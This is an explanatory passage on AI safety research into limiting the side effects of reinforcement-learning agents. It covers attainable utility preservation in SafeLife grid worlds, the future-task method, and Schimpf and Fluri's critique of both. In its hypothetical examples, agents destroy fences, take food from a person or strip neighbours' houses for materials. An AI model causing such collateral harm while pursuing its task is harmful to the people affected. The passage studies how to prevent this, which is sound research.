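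Coarsening can still hide harm. If the robot's model doesn't distinguish an intact fence from an eaten one, no auxiliary goal can depend on the difference. The choice of goals matters too, and in practice it depends on how the agent represents what it sees.

Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow or die by simple rules. The agent earned rewards for building patterns or removing red cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. To produce its single auxiliary goal, they let the agent explore at random and trained a small network, called an encoder, to compress each view of the grid into one number. In a second version, a random formula produced the number instead.

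| Task | Side effects with the trained encoder, relative to no penalty | Side effects with the random formula |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | as many as a second type of unpenalised agent |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same as no penalty |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | slightly more than with the encoder |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

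On the last task, the agent with the encoder also earned 11% more reward than the unpenalised one. That was a strong result for 2020, and nobody had to specify which patterns mattered. But replacing the trained encoder with a random formula removed most of the benefit on two of the four tasks, so the method still depends on a representation. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In further tests with more training levels, side effects tended to increase, although the penalised agents still caused fewer than the unpenalised ones. A high enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving.

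The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues rewards an agent for remaining able to reach other states after it finishes its task. Each possible goal state has the same weight, and reaching it sooner is worth more. This reward alone would give the agent a reason to take food from a person about to eat it, since some future task might need the food. The researchers therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing, and give no credit for goals the idle agent could no longer reach. They prove that, in an environment without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere.

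Equal weights make the method sensitive to how finely the model divides states. Suppose a model has two states, "fence intact" and "fence eaten", and nobody can restore an eaten fence. Eating the fence then rules out half of all future tasks. If the model instead distinguishes nine ways for the remains to lie on the ground, and the robot can rearrange them freely, eating the fence rules out only one task in ten. The calculated loss falls by 80%, though the fence is just as badly damaged. Splitting "intact" into nine colours would instead increase the loss.

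Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, reviewed both methods along with relative reachability, the earlier measure that Krakovna used in the box-pushing experiment. They point out that relative reachability and the future-task method assume an agent that can observe the whole state of the world. Attainable utility preservation might not need this if the agent can learn how achievable its auxiliary goals are. But with all three methods, the agent has to learn such values before the method can protect anything. Values learned in a simulator may be wrong in the real world, and an agent that learns them in the real world can do damage in the meantime. Schimpf and Fluri argue this without experiments of their own, but the SafeLife agent did need over a million steps of preparation before its penalty began.

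They also object that none of the three methods distinguishes good large effects from bad ones. A robot that builds a house rules out every future task that needs its plot of land empty. The designer could lower the penalty weight until building was worthwhile, but that would also reduce the penalty for stripping the neighbours' houses for materials. To exempt the lost plot and still penalise the stripped houses, the designer would have to say which lost options the task justifies.
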